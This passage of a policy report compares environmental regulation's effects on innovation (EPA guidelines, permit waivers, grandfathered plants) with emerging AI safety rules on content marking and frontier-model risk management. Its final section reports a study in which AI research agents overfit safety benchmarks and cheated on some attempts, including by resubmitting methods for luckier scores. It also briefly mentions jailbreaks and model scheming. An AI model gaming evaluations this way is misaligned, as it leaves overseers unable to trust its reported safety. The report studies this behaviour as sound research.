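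EPA first ranked industries by the concentration of pollutants in their wastewater, then by the total amount they discharged. The two rankings differed markedly, but EPA kept the same list of industries for closer review.

The court ruled 2–1 against EPA in June 2025. It accepted that EPA may concentrate on the most harmful discharges, and that a shortage of staff or money can justify leaving an outdated limit in place. But it held that EPA must review every guideline and cannot reasonably judge whether revision is appropriate while ignoring changes in treatment technology. EPA can learn little about the benefit of a new limit from the amount an industry discharges unless it also considers how much further plants could cut their discharges.

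The court found two other gaps in the ranking:

- **Factories that use public sewers.** EPA's data covered only factories that discharge directly into rivers and other waters. By its own count, there are 35,000 to 45,000 of these, compared with 129,000 that send their wastewater to public treatment plants.
- **Pollutants without limits.** Factories generally report only the pollutants that their permits restrict. Just 9 of the 331 facilities in the refining data reported total nitrogen, for example. An industry can therefore look cleaner than it is because its guideline leaves a pollutant out, which then makes EPA less likely to revise the guideline.

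Judge Carlos Bea dissented on jurisdiction. He argued that the groups were challenging EPA's screening method rather than the content of the limits, and that under a 2008 precedent they could not bring such a case directly to an appeals court.

If the decision stands, it could restore part of the link between invention and regulation. An equipment maker could submit good evidence of a better treatment to EPA, which would then need a sound explanation for keeping the old limit. But the court sent the matter back for EPA to reconsider or explain, without ordering tighter limits, so the agency could still keep all seven guidelines as they are by writing a better justification. On November 14, 2025, the court gave EPA more time to seek a rehearing, according to Inside EPA's *9th Circuit punts rehearing deadline for ELG revision ruling* (2025).

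EPA can also complete a review and still leave the old limits in place. Meat and poultry processing was among the nine industries that state officials identified in GAO's survey. EPA later studied the industry and in January 2024 published proposed limits that, according to environmental groups, would have restricted phosphorus from 126 plants. It then withdrew the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Groups Challenge EPA Refusal to Limit Slaughterhouse Pollution* (2025) reports that eight groups challenged the withdrawal in the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. A company that had developed phosphorus treatment for those plants would have lost a potential national market when EPA withdrew the proposal.

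## Obstacles to the first user of a new control method

Some better control methods already meet the current limit, so their makers don't have to wait for a stricter limit. But the makers still need a first customer, who usually has to get a permit before using the method and breaks the law if it fails to meet the limit.

### One manager's choice

Suppose the manager of a large city bakery wants to install a new oven. Dough gives off ethanol, which contributes to smog, and the bakery must remove at least 80 percent of it. The reference technology is a catalytic oxidizer, which burns the ethanol and removes 96 percent. A vendor offers a heat exchanger that condenses the ethanol into water and would save $1 million over its life, but no bakery has used one. The dollar figure is invented.

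The permit writer has approved many oxidizers and can approve another quickly. The heat exchanger needs a longer review, so the oven opens six months late and the bakery loses $300,000 in profit. The bakery also spends $100,000 on extra testing to show that the method should work. If the device then removes only 78 percent of the ethanol, the bakery is in violation even though it has made almost all of the required cut. It wastes $900,000 on the failed equipment and its removal, pays $600,000 in penalties, and still has to buy the oxidizer.

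If p is the chance of failure, the expected gain from choosing the heat exchanger, in thousands of dollars, is

1,000 × (1 − p) − 400 − 1,500p = 600 − 2,500p

The manager should choose the new device only if p, its chance of failure, is below 24 percent. Without the delay, the extra testing and the penalties, the manager could accept a p of up to 53 percent. Under a tax on ethanol emissions, a near miss would cost much less, because the bakery would just pay tax on the extra 2 percent. The vendor could lower p by refining the device in commercial use, but it needs a first customer to do that.

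Permits can take a long time even for familiar equipment. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites an average permitting time of 496 days for new coal boilers between 2002 and 2014. That figure doesn't measure how much time an untried method adds, but when the wait is already this long, a manager has reason to avoid anything that might extend it.

### What happened in six industries

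The bakery example is based on a real case. Swift (1998), in *Barriers to Environmental Technology Innovation and Use*, examined six industries and found different obstacles in each:

| Industry | Pollution problem | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Baking | Ethanol from ovens | A limit that only one approved technology could meet; an unsuitable test method; separate approval in each state |
| Dry cleaning | Perchloroethylene, a toxic solvent | Little research money among 30,000 small businesses; "dry clean only" labels that exposed cleaners to liability if they used water |
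| Electric utilities | Sulfur dioxide | Limits before 1990 that favored scrubbers over cleaner coal; later, state utility rules that discouraged permit trading |
| Iron and steel | Spent acid from cleaning steel | Hazardous-waste rules that made recycling expensive; cheap disposal; little research money |
| Pulp and paper | Chlorinated compounds from bleaching | A cost of $10 million to $20 million to convert an existing mill; almost no new mills |
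| Wastewater treatment | Municipal sewage | Shrinking public funds; cautious administrators; state codes written for conventional equipment |

In the baking case, initial tests showed the heat exchanger a few percentage points short of the required 80 percent. The bakers offered to more than make up the difference by cutting emissions from their own vehicles, but the rule did not allow it. Part of the shortfall may have been measurement error, because EPA's standard test read too high in moist exhaust like that from bakery ovens. The vendor therefore had to persuade regulators to accept both a different test and a different device. Persuading regulators took longer than persuading the bakers, and approval in Maryland did not carry over to other states.

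This comes close to the evidence that Driesen said was missing, of firms giving up a cheap, compliant innovation because of permit trouble, except that the vendor could not at first show that the device complied. It shows how a numerical limit can work like a design standard when only one technology meets it and the others cannot get the commercial trials they need to improve.

State codes set actual design standards for sewage plants, specifying details such as the size of aeration tanks and the amount of chlorine. Some state purchasing laws also ruled out a new technology unless at least two companies offered something similar.

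Swift, who favored emissions caps, concluded that technology-based limits were a major barrier to innovation. His cases only partly support this. He found that an emission limit had made a single technology dominant in two industries, baking and electricity. In dry cleaning, papermaking and sewage treatment, money was a large part of the problem, and a cap would not have made rebuilding a paper mill cheaper. He also wrote that scrubbers improved very little before 1990, which conflicts with the engineering cost studies that Taylor and colleagues used.

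Customer demand can matter more than permits. Popp found that consumers who wanted paper with less chlorine prompted substantial innovation in pulp bleaching before governments regulated it, though the new methods needed regulation to spread widely. In the United States, according to Swift, the few companies that went chlorine-free suffered when customers stopped paying extra for their paper.

Investors told Swift that they avoided environmental technology because it needed approval from regulators as well as customers, and because permits divided the country into more than 100 small markets. Swift contrasted this with medicines, which cost over $100 million and took ten years to get through US approval, but could then be sold in 80 percent of the world market. Venture capital for environmental technology fell from $200 million in 1990 to $30 million in 1996.

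Permits probably don't explain that whole decline. The same kinds of permits existed in the late 1980s, when venture capital was rising. The environmental industry's revenue growth also slowed, from about 9 percent a year at the end of the 1980s to about 1 percent in 1996, which would have made the industry less attractive to investors under any permit system.

### American innovation waivers

In 1977 Congress tried to make new methods less risky to adopt by adding innovation waivers to the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Section 111(j) of the Clean Air Act allows waivers of the new source performance standards for new plants. If the new system fails, the plant can get up to three more years to install conventional equipment. Section 113(d)(4) offered existing plants a delay of up to five years, with no extra time after a failure.

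Few companies applied. Ashford and colleagues report the results of a government-sponsored survey up to January 1980:

| | Section 111(j), new plants | Section 113(d)(4), existing plants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5 | about 18 |
| Approved | 0 | 1 |
| Denied | 1 | 6 |
| Abandoned | 1 | 2 |
| Pending | 3 | 6 |
| Outcome not identified | 0 | about 3 |

The legal test was part of the problem, because applicants under section 111(j) had to show both that a technology was not yet "adequately demonstrated" and that it "will operate effectively," and EPA gave no guidance on how much evidence would satisfy both conditions. Companies also thought the time limits were too short for untested processes.

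EPA put its enforcement office in charge of the waivers, and the office expected many companies to apply in order to delay compliance. It interpreted the law narrowly and did little to publicize it. Its concern was reasonable, since many applicants thought a waiver automatically exempted them from penalties. But fewer companies applied than it expected, partly because they could delay in other ways, such as negotiating a new schedule with EPA.

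In the bakery example, a waiver might not help if applying for it takes time. A waiver that removed the $600,000 in penalties without causing any delay would let the manager accept a 32 percent chance of failure instead of 24 percent. But if applying for it delayed the oven by another six months, the acceptable chance would fall to 16 percent, and the manager would do better without the waiver.

The owner of a power plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania, also faced a long delay. It applied in November 1977 for a waiver to use an advanced coal-cleaning system instead of a scrubber, and EPA took several years to decide whether the system counted as innovative. After EPA approved the waiver, the plant cut its emissions from more than 3.0 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu to 1.4, still above its limit of 1.2. EPA chose not to penalize the owner, because the owner had made a good-faith effort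 and the system was expected to use less energy and produce less waste than a scrubber.

Ashford and colleagues call this a "fail-soft" approach and recommend it, with close monitoring to prevent abuse. The case also shows the limits of a waiver. Homer City's system removed more than half of the sulfur, far more than ordinary coal cleaning could. But a plant covered by the 1979 rule would have had to remove about 80 percent from the same coal, so it would still have needed a scrubber.

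EPA's rules have offered a similar waiver from BACT permits since 1980. Companies had requested or received very few, according to *ICT Waiver Discussion* (2010), slides from the Clean Air Act Advisory Committee, which advises EPA. In its 1990 permit manual, EPA said that once one plant had a waiver for a technology, similar plants were unlikely to get one, because the technology would no longer be innovative. That left the second user without protection, even though a single trial may not be enough to show that a method is reliable. By contrast, section 111(j) of the Clean Air Act allows as many waivers as EPA needs to find out whether a system works.

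In 1996 EPA proposed a waiver under which a permit would define both a "marginal" and a "gross" failure. Only a gross failure would force the plant to replace or rebuild its equipment, within 18 months. A bakery that removed 78 percent of its ethanol instead of 80 would probably not have had to do so. EPA also asked whether innovators should be able to sell or save any emission cuts beyond what they had promised, which would have given them a reward as well as protection. EPA left the waiver out of the permit reforms it completed in 2002.

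The water waiver, section 301(k), gave plants more time to meet BAT limits if they installed an innovative system that could work across their industry. *Innovative Technology Extensions Under §301(k) of Clean Water Act* (Rogers 1978), an EPA legal memorandum, confirmed that extensions could run until mid-1987 and cover toxic pollutants. But EPA did not issue final rules for the extensions until June 1984, which left companies about three years to apply, build the system and make it work.

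The water waiver had a clearer legal test than section 111(j), and EPA reported early applications with projected savings of more than $8 million. Even so, Ashford and colleagues judged that the air and water waivers had encouraged very little innovation. The later version of the water waiver, in *33 USC 1311*, allows an extension of up to two years past the normal deadline. The 1990s rule for paper mills gave companies 5, 10 or 15 extra years if they adopted more advanced technology.

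### Testing emerging techniques in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which revised the 2010 law on industrial emissions, gives leading companies more flexible permit rules for testing techniques with better environmental performance, according to the news service IEU Monitoring. Like the American waivers, these rules make it less risky to be first, but they could have the same problems if approval is slow or the trial period is too short.

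The revision also introduced limits on plants' use of resources such as energy. According to a European Parliament summary, these limits are only indicative for emerging techniques. A plant using such a technique could therefore narrowly miss its energy target without breaking the law, but it would still have to meet its pollution limits.

A new European center called INCITE will collect environmental and economic information on new techniques and publish it online. This could ease the burden of proof, because a permit writer in one country could look up results from another. American vendors had no such help when they moved from state to state. However, published results may not show whether a technique will work at a particular plant. Swift found that American companies usually ran their own tests even after an independent program had verified a technology, because they needed to know whether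 it suited their equipment.

### Why strict limits for new plants keep old ones running

New plants are often the best place to try new methods, because their owners don't have to rebuild existing equipment. But many laws impose stricter limits on new plants than on old ones. Stavins calls this vintage-differentiated regulation in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*. The usual form is "grandfathering," in which older plants are exempt or face weaker limits.

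Suppose an old power plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to keep running and emits 4 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million Btu. A replacement would cost $27, including construction, but the law requires it to have a scrubber that adds $6. That brings the total to $33, so the owner keeps the old plant. A weaker rule that allowed 1.2 pounds and added $2 would have made the replacement worthwhile, so the stricter rule leaves the air dirtier than the weaker one would have. The makers of new boilers and scrubbers also lose a customer.

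When Congress imposed strict permit requirements on new coal plants in 1977, lawmakers expected the old ones to close after about 30 years of service. More than 40 percent of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018. To find out how much of this was due to the exemption, Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers with those subject to the requirements. They found that an exempt boiler

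- was 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year,
- ran for about 787 more hours a year, and
- emitted 2.05 more pounds of sulfur dioxide per megawatt of capacity for each hour it ran.

The effect on survival is small in any one year but adds up over decades. The average boiler in the data had about a 1.8 percent chance of closing each year. At that rate, 58 percent of boilers would still be running after 30 years. If the exemption lowered the annual chance to 0.3 percent, about 92 percent would still be running.

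Bialek and colleagues estimate that without the exemption, the older boilers would have emitted 1.6 million fewer tons of sulfur dioxide in 1998, which they value at $65 billion in avoided damage. The dollar figure is rough and depends heavily on the assumed harm from each ton. The estimates for survival and operating hours are more direct, but exempt boilers are also older, so it is hard to separate the effects of the exemption from those of age. Differences in the rules for boilers of different sizes and uses helped somewhat, and the researchers also controlled for state sulfur limits.

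International evidence is similar. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival* examined coal-fired units in 31 countries from 1962 to 2012. According to Bialek and colleagues' summary, plants retired significantly later where the rules for old and new plants differed more.

The exemption can also discourage owners from improving the plants they keep. An old American plant loses its exemption if its owner makes a "major modification." An owner might turn down a more efficient component because installing it could lead to an order to buy a scrubber. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that owners invested less in their plants when EPA was more likely to enforce the modification rule.

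Clean air rules did not favor old plants everywhere. Clay and Jha found that the power industry limited its productivity losses under the Clean Air Act by shifting output away from older, less productive plants. The losses they measured came from rules in areas that failed national air standards, where states had to control existing plants as well as new ones. Bialek and colleagues found a weaker bias against new plants in those areas and in states with strict sulfur rules. Regulators can therefore reduce the bias by tightening limits on old plants, without loosening limits on new ones.

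### Chlorine plants that closed instead of converting

In the chlorine industry, regulation helped a cleaner technology spread mainly by closing old plants. Manufacturers make chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water in one of three kinds of cell. Mercury cells can release mercury, diaphragm cells contain asbestos, and the newer membrane cells are the cleanest.

| Share of US chlorine capacity | 1975 | 2001 |
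|---|---|---|
| Mercury cells | 22% | 10% |
| Diaphragm cells | 73% | 67% |
| Membrane cells | less than 1% | 20% |

Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion*, studied how this change came about. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a plant will convert or close in a given year if it has not already done so:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(X′β)

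Here h₀(t) is the underlying chance in year t, X describes the plant and the rules it faces, and β measures how much each of these matters.

Only eight of the 51 plants with complete data converted to membrane cells between 1976 and 2001. Rules aimed at chlorine plants had no statistically significant effect on conversion, and the heavily regulated mercury plants were no more likely to convert than diaphragm plants. But with so few conversions, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

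Economic conditions had a clearer influence. A typical plant had a 1.28 percent chance of converting in a given year, and a 10 percent rise in the price of chlorine lowered that chance by 0.26 percentage points. Snyder and colleagues suggest that managers were reluctant to stop production to convert when chlorine prices were high. A manager may therefore put off adopting a cleaner method even when the regulator would approve it.

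Closures were much more common. In a slightly larger sample of 55 plants, 21 shut down. The rules that seemed to matter most applied to the industries that bought chlorine. The Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, phased out ozone-depleting chemicals made with chlorine, and the rule that pushed paper mills toward cleaner bleaching also reduced demand for chlorine. A typical plant had a 2.1 percent chance of closing in a given year. The estimated chance was about 13 percent for plants affected by the paper rule and 17 percent for those affected by the Montreal Protocol.

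When an old plant closes, membrane cells make up a larger share of the industry even if nobody installs one. If two of ten equal-sized plants use membrane cells and two of the others shut down, the membrane share rises from 20 to 25 percent. The closures reduce pollution but give membrane cell makers no new sales.

The estimates for closures are also uncertain. The paper rule affected only about 15 of the 1,181 yearly plant records. In their main model, Snyder and colleagues assumed that the underlying chance of closing stayed constant. In versions where they let it change, it rose over time, and the estimated effects of the paper rule and the Montreal Protocol were still large but no longer statistically significant.

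## AI safety rules that name a technique, a result or a process

Few AI laws so far require a particular safety technique. The most technical requirements are for marking AI-generated content, while laws on the most powerful models mainly regulate how developers assess and manage risk. None of the main European, Chinese and US provisions sets a numerical standard for how safe a model must be.

Suppose lawmakers want to stop chatbots from helping users build biological weapons. They could require every developer to install a specific filter that screens users' questions, which would be a design standard. They could set a performance standard, such as allowing harmful help in no more than one of every 10,000 attempts. Or they could regulate each developer's internal process by requiring it to study the risk, choose its own safeguards and document what it did. Scholars call this management-based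 regulation.

### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its audio, images, video and text "in a machine-readable format" so that others can detect that they are artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible," taking into account cost and the state of the art. The article names no technique, so it works like a performance standard without numbers. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, though systems already on the market had until December 2, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies that violate it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

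The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) supplies the missing method. Companies that sign it generally have to mark content in two ways. One is metadata, information attached to a file, which the company signs digitally so that others can detect changes to it. The other is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. A screenshot of an image discards the metadata but may preserve the watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. A company may also keep logs of what its system generates, but logs alone don't satisfy the code.

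Signatories can use a different technique if they prove to regulators that it performs at least as well. Until recognized benchmarks exist, they may rely on their own documented tests. Companies can also refuse to sign and comply another way. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) expects these companies to compare their measures with the code's and warns that they may face more requests for information. The law therefore lets companies choose their techniques, but makes the code's two layers the easiest choice. Stewart made the same point about factories that install a regulator's reference technology.

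For metadata, the choice may be narrower still. The code doesn't name a standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, thinks only C2PA meets the code's criteria. C2PA is an open standard for signed records of where content came from.

The guidelines define "state of the art" as methods that are "accepted as good practice," which need not include experimental research. Companies don't have to use a technique that isn't yet on the market, but they must adapt their marking as the technology improves. The European Commission approved this text on July 20, 2026. However, the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

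China's rules prescribe the method in much more detail. Its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, require visible or audible labels on content that could mislead people, as well as hidden labels in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies what the labels must look or sound like. The height of the characters in an image label must be at least 5 percent of the image's shortest side. A video label must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

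California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio from systems with more than one million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure with their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove," as far as is technically feasible, and consistent with widely accepted industry standards. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from January to August 2, 2026.

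Suppose a company invents a watermark that survives every common edit and can hold as much information as metadata. In Europe, the company could drop the metadata layer once it had evidence that the watermark alone performed as well. In California, it could use the watermark immediately if the method fits accepted industry standards, which could be hard to show for something new. In China, it would still have to add the metadata and the visible label.

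### Rules about how developers manage risk

Marking rules aim to prevent deception, but for risks such as biological weapons or loss of human control over AI, European law relies on the developer's own process. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks," and the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to do this. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

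This code is voluntary too. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

A developer that follows the chapter must examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. It then tests the model and may release it only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error. It must justify that judgment in a report to the EU's AI Office.

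The tiers must be measurable, but the developer chooses them. One company might set a tier at the point where a model helps novices complete 50 percent of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and another might set it at 80 percent. Both could comply if they justified their choices.

The chapter also leaves the choice of safeguards open. It lists eight examples, including filtering the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. It is more prescriptive about protecting models from theft. An appendix lists security measures, but a developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

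"State of the art" is a more demanding standard here than in the marking guidelines. The safety chapter defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice." If two leading companies adopted a new way of testing for dangerous capabilities, it would probably count as state of the art long before it became accepted good practice. The chapter applies the term most directly to testing models, modeling how harm could occur and estimating risk. Safeguards only have to be "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them, although under an introductory clause this will often require the state of the art. The definition includes no procedure for deciding what is at the forefront, which may be difficult when companies keep some of their safety work private.

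*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of August 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute and state laws supplied many of the binding rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets risk thresholds, tests its models and chooses safeguards, but the law does not prescribe the thresholds, tests or safeguards themselves. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

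New York's RAISE Act originally included a rule about results. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Provision | Status in December 2026 | Who can update it | Does it accept another method? |
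|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | Binding | EU legislature; the Commission interprets it | Yes, it names no method |
| EU marking code | Voluntary | AI Office can organize updates | Yes, with proof of equal performance |
| China's labeling measures and standard | Binding | The issuing agencies and national standards authorities | No general provision for substitutes |
| California AI Transparency Act | Binding, with a start date of August 2, 2026 | State legislature | Yes, within accepted industry standards |
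| EU safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | AI Office can organize updates; developers revise their own frameworks | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Binding | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency; developers revise their own frameworks | Yes, the developer chooses |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | State legislature and a new state office that can write rules | Yes, the developer chooses |

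The AI Office plans to review the marking code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's web page on the code. Developers that follow the safety chapter must reassess their own frameworks at least every 12 months after a model's release, and sooner if a serious incident or a new capability casts doubt on them.

### Why no rule sets a measurable level of safety

Several provisions come close to specifying a numerical result. The marking code requires companies to demonstrate "low error rates" in detection but gives no figure. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the scale of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, but doesn't set a maximum probability for such an event. The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy." The EU has postponed the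 rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The rule closest to a measurable target concerns theft. Under the safety chapter, a developer's security must aim to stop at least outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A developer could test its security by hiring such a team to try to break in. But the chapter does not use that test to determine compliance, and one failed attack would be weak evidence that the next would also fail.

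Some outcomes are easier to prohibit than to measure. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown. Such a ban specifies the outcome to prevent, but regulators still need a way to judge whether a company has done enough to prevent it.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why it is so hard to write a numerical standard for general-purpose AI. A system that predicts loan defaults has one task, a known range of inputs and records of who actually defaulted, so different evaluators can run the same test and compare results. A general-purpose model has no single task to measure, so evaluators test broad capabilities, often with multiple-choice questions, and the scores can be a poor guide to what happens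 when people use the model.

The imagined limit of one failure in 10,000 attempts shows what this means in practice. If a model fails exactly that often, the chance that it passes n independent attempts without a failure is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This falls to 5 percent at about 30,000 attempts, so an evaluator who saw no failures in that many could be fairly confident that the model met the limit. A computer can easily run 30,000 tests, but it is much harder to ensure that they resemble what a determined attacker would try, and an attacker who finds one method that works can repeat it. A power plant's scrubber doesn't have this problem, because the exhaust doesn't adapt to it.

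### The case for specific rules and for flexible ones

With a specific rule, companies know what to do and regulators know what to check. An inspector can measure the height of the label China requires on AI-generated content in seconds. Deciding whether a developer's safeguards are "appropriate" takes expertise, access to the model and judgment, and the developer can dispute the answer.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews similar complaints about the safety policies that AI companies wrote for themselves. OpenAI's policy, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with dangerous weapons, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Outsiders can't easily verify a promise like that, or compare one company's thresholds with another's. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies break each dangerous capability into the simpler skills a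 model would need first. All companies would then test for the same skills, and the results would show how close a model was to the dangerous capability.

The European code has adopted only part of this approach. It requires tiers to be measurable. An earlier draft, quoted by Pistillo, also called for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible, but the final wording on tiers omits this. SB 53 gives companies even more latitude and may encourage them to publish vague commitments, because precise ones are easier for the attorney general to enforce.

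The argument for flexibility is that specific rules can become outdated or fail to serve their purpose, and Pistillo's own evidence supports it. When OpenAI published its policy in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. Within about a year, newer models had raised the concern that AI might scheme, or covertly pursue goals its developers did not intend. The policy didn't cover this risk. A law that had copied the policy's list of risks would have had the same gap, and a legislature might have taken years to fill it.

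Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025), in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation because they think AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed prescriptions. They compare good regulation to a dog's leash, which allows movement but works only if someone keeps hold of it. The main weakness of process rules is that a company can produce every required document and still make a poor decision, so regulators need enough staff and technical knowledge to challenge what the documents contain.

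Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators focus on how people use AI and what harm results, and rely sparingly on technical measures such as a model's size or the computing power used to train it. These measures are easy to define but are often poor predictors of the harm a model will do in a particular setting. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has this problem. But a rule about uses would be harder to apply to a risk such as model theft, which can arise before anyone has a legitimate use for the model. Thresholds may be more defensible for deciding which companies must investigate their risks than for deciding which models are safe.

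Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that lawmakers begin with broad principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. Their recommendation assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new and that developers are best placed to improve them. It also requires governments to build expertise quickly, since principles give a weak regulator very little to enforce.

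Europe's marking rules have followed roughly this path, from a general duty in the statute to a code that names two techniques, watermarks and signed metadata. Both were mature enough for the code's drafters to choose, although watermarks still had no interoperability standards. Safeguards against loss of control are less settled, and the safety chapter is less specific about them. It is more specific about security, where developers can draw on established practice from outside AI. The right degree of detail can therefore differ within a single law, and a regulator could standardize how companies test for a danger before it knows which safeguard they should use.

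## Which innovation effects carry over to AI safety techniques

No major AI law yet sets a numerical target for a safeguard against dangerous misuse, so nobody has observed how such a rule affects research. The history of pollution control suggests some likely effects, but each depends on conditions that may not hold for AI.

Suppose a law requires every developer of a powerful model to run an output filter, a program that reads the model's answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The filter must be a text classifier, which is software trained to sort text into categories, and it must block at least 95 percent of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous answers that the regulator keeps secret. Naming the type of filter makes this a design standard, and the required score adds a performance standard.

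| Effect in pollution control | Condition it needs | Does AI meet the condition? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward beyond the limit | Doing more costs money and earns nothing | Partly, since customers and reputation reward some extra safety | Mostly analogy |
| Research redirected | Only some methods count toward compliance | Yes, if the law names a technique | Analogy, plus AI evidence that priorities change fast |
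| Demand created | Many firms must buy something they lack | Partly, since a few developers dominate and can build their own | Mostly analogy |
| Limits left unrevised | Technology changes faster than the rule | Yes, more than for pollution | AI evidence on speed, analogy on regulators |
| First users deterred | A new method needs approval or a risky trial | Less than for pollution, unless the law requires approval | Analogy |

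### Why a developer might stop at 95 percent

Coal plants under the 90 percent rule seldom bought scrubbers that removed more, because extra removal cost money and earned nothing. A stricter AI filter also has a drawback, because it blocks more harmless answers by mistake. Suppose that catching 95 percent of dangerous answers means blocking 1 harmless answer in 1,000, and catching 99 percent means blocking 5 in 1,000. A service that gives 100 million harmless answers a day would then block 400,000 more of them each day at the stricter setting.

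If a researcher then invents a better classifier, the developer could use it to catch more dangerous answers, or keep catching 95 percent and block fewer harmless ones by mistake. Customers would notice fewer mistaken blocks, but the law doesn't reward catching more than it requires. Scrubber owners could likewise have used better scrubbers to remove more pollution, but they mostly used them to save money.

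The protection lost this way could be substantial. Someone who tries ten unrelated ways of getting a dangerous answer has a 40 percent chance of getting past a 95 percent filter at least once:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

Against a 99 percent filter, the chance is about 10 percent.

AI developers have reasons that coal plants lacked for exceeding a legal minimum. They could lose customers and face lawsuits after a disaster, and some have set themselves public goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal from February 2026 to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic reported that it met the goal in October, almost three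 months early. This is the company's own assessment, and it doesn't show how developers would behave once a law had made 95 percent the accepted figure.

### Passing the test without becoming safer

Raising a scrubber's removal rate from 90 to 95 percent halved the sulfur dioxide that escaped into the air. By contrast, there is direct evidence from AI that a safeguard's score on a fixed test can rise without making anyone safer.

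Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The team targeted a single benchmark, and its best method closed 71 percent of the gap. On two other tests of the same weakness, the method closed 2 percent of the gap in one and made the model worse in the other.

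The agents never saw the benchmark's questions, so keeping a test set secret is not enough if developers can keep adjusting their filters and checking the score.

A larger trial on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents worked on jailbreaks, each team with a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed between 24 and 79 percent of the gap on its own team's benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no average difference on three tests the teams had not worked on. The agents did much better when Chen and colleagues scored them on three to five benchmarks at once. For all ten behaviors, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents didn't know about.

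These experiments changed how models were trained and did not involve separate filters, so applying their results to the filter rule is an inference. But a developer tuning a filter to one fixed score could also improve the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

Developers could also pass by luck. A filter that blocks 94 percent of dangerous answers overall has about a 10 percent chance of blocking at least 950 of a random 1,000. If a developer submitted ten such filters with unrelated mistakes, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one would pass. Some of the agents tried something like this. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including 26 in which the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

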